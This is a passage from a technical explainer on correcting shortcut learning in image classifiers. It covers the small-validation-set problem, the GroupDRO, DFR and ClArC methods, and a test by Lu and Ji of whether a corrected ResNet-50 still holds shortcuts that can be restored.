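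Such a small validation set is unreliable even when its labels are correct. With four groups of two pictures each, one picture changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. When developers try many layers, directions and penalty strengths, some version will probably get those few pictures right by luck. This affects RR-ClArC most, because it has the most settings to choose and its results vary greatly with them. Developers with few exceptions may therefore benefit more from collecting additional exceptions for the validation set than from using a more elaborate correction.

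If a dataset has no exceptions, GroupDRO and DFR can't be used as described, because some groups are empty. The ClArC methods can still work if one class has pictures both with and without the artifact. CFKD can generate the missing combinations if its image generator can produce them convincingly.

### Shortcuts that come back

A corrected network can give the right answers while its activations still contain the shortcut. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) distinguishes merely readable information, which a new classifier can find in the activations, from a restorable shortcut, which the network's own last layer uses again if that information is strengthened.

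They tested seven methods on ResNet-50 networks. Three were corrections for shortcuts, including GroupDRO and DFR. The other four were adapted from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove specified information from a trained model. The main datasets were birds with land or water backgrounds, faces classified by hair colour, and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. The shortcuts in these datasets are not artifacts, but the researchers also tested the methods on skin images with timestamps.

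On the bird pictures, DFR raised accuracy in the worst group from 11.8 to 81.3 per cent, and GroupDRO raised it to 64.0. However, within each type of bird, a new linear classifier still identified the background correctly 84.6 per cent of the time on average in the corrected networks, compared with 85.0 per cent in the uncorrected one. This is expected for DFR, since retraining the last layer doesn't change the activations that feed into it.

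To test whether the shortcut was restorable, Lu and Ji found the direction u that separated the two backgrounds within each class. They then exaggerated each picture's difference from the class average μ along that direction:

x′ = x + β uuᵀ(x − μ)

With β = 2, a difference of 0.5 becomes 1.5. They passed the result to the network's original last layer and counted how many new errors followed the shortcut.

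The four unlearning methods often failed this test. Their worst-group accuracy fell sharply, and they made many more errors in the direction of the shortcut, especially on birds. DFR and GroupDRO were often less affected, though not on every dataset. The exaggeration had little effect on a network trained from the start on balanced groups, so it doesn't ruin a classifier by itself.

The test is artificial because it changes activations directly and uses each picture's correct label to choose the direction. A restorable shortcut may therefore never cause an error on real pictures. Readable information is a more practical concern when developers reuse an encoder. If a new dataset links the same watermark to a class, a new last layer can learn the shortcut again, even if the old layer stopped using it.

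Lu and Ji did not test P-ClArC. An exact projection gives every picture the same component along v at the layer where it is applied, so no difference along v remains there to exaggerate. But if the CAV is misaligned, part of the artifact remains in other directions, and a later layer or a new classifier can still use it.
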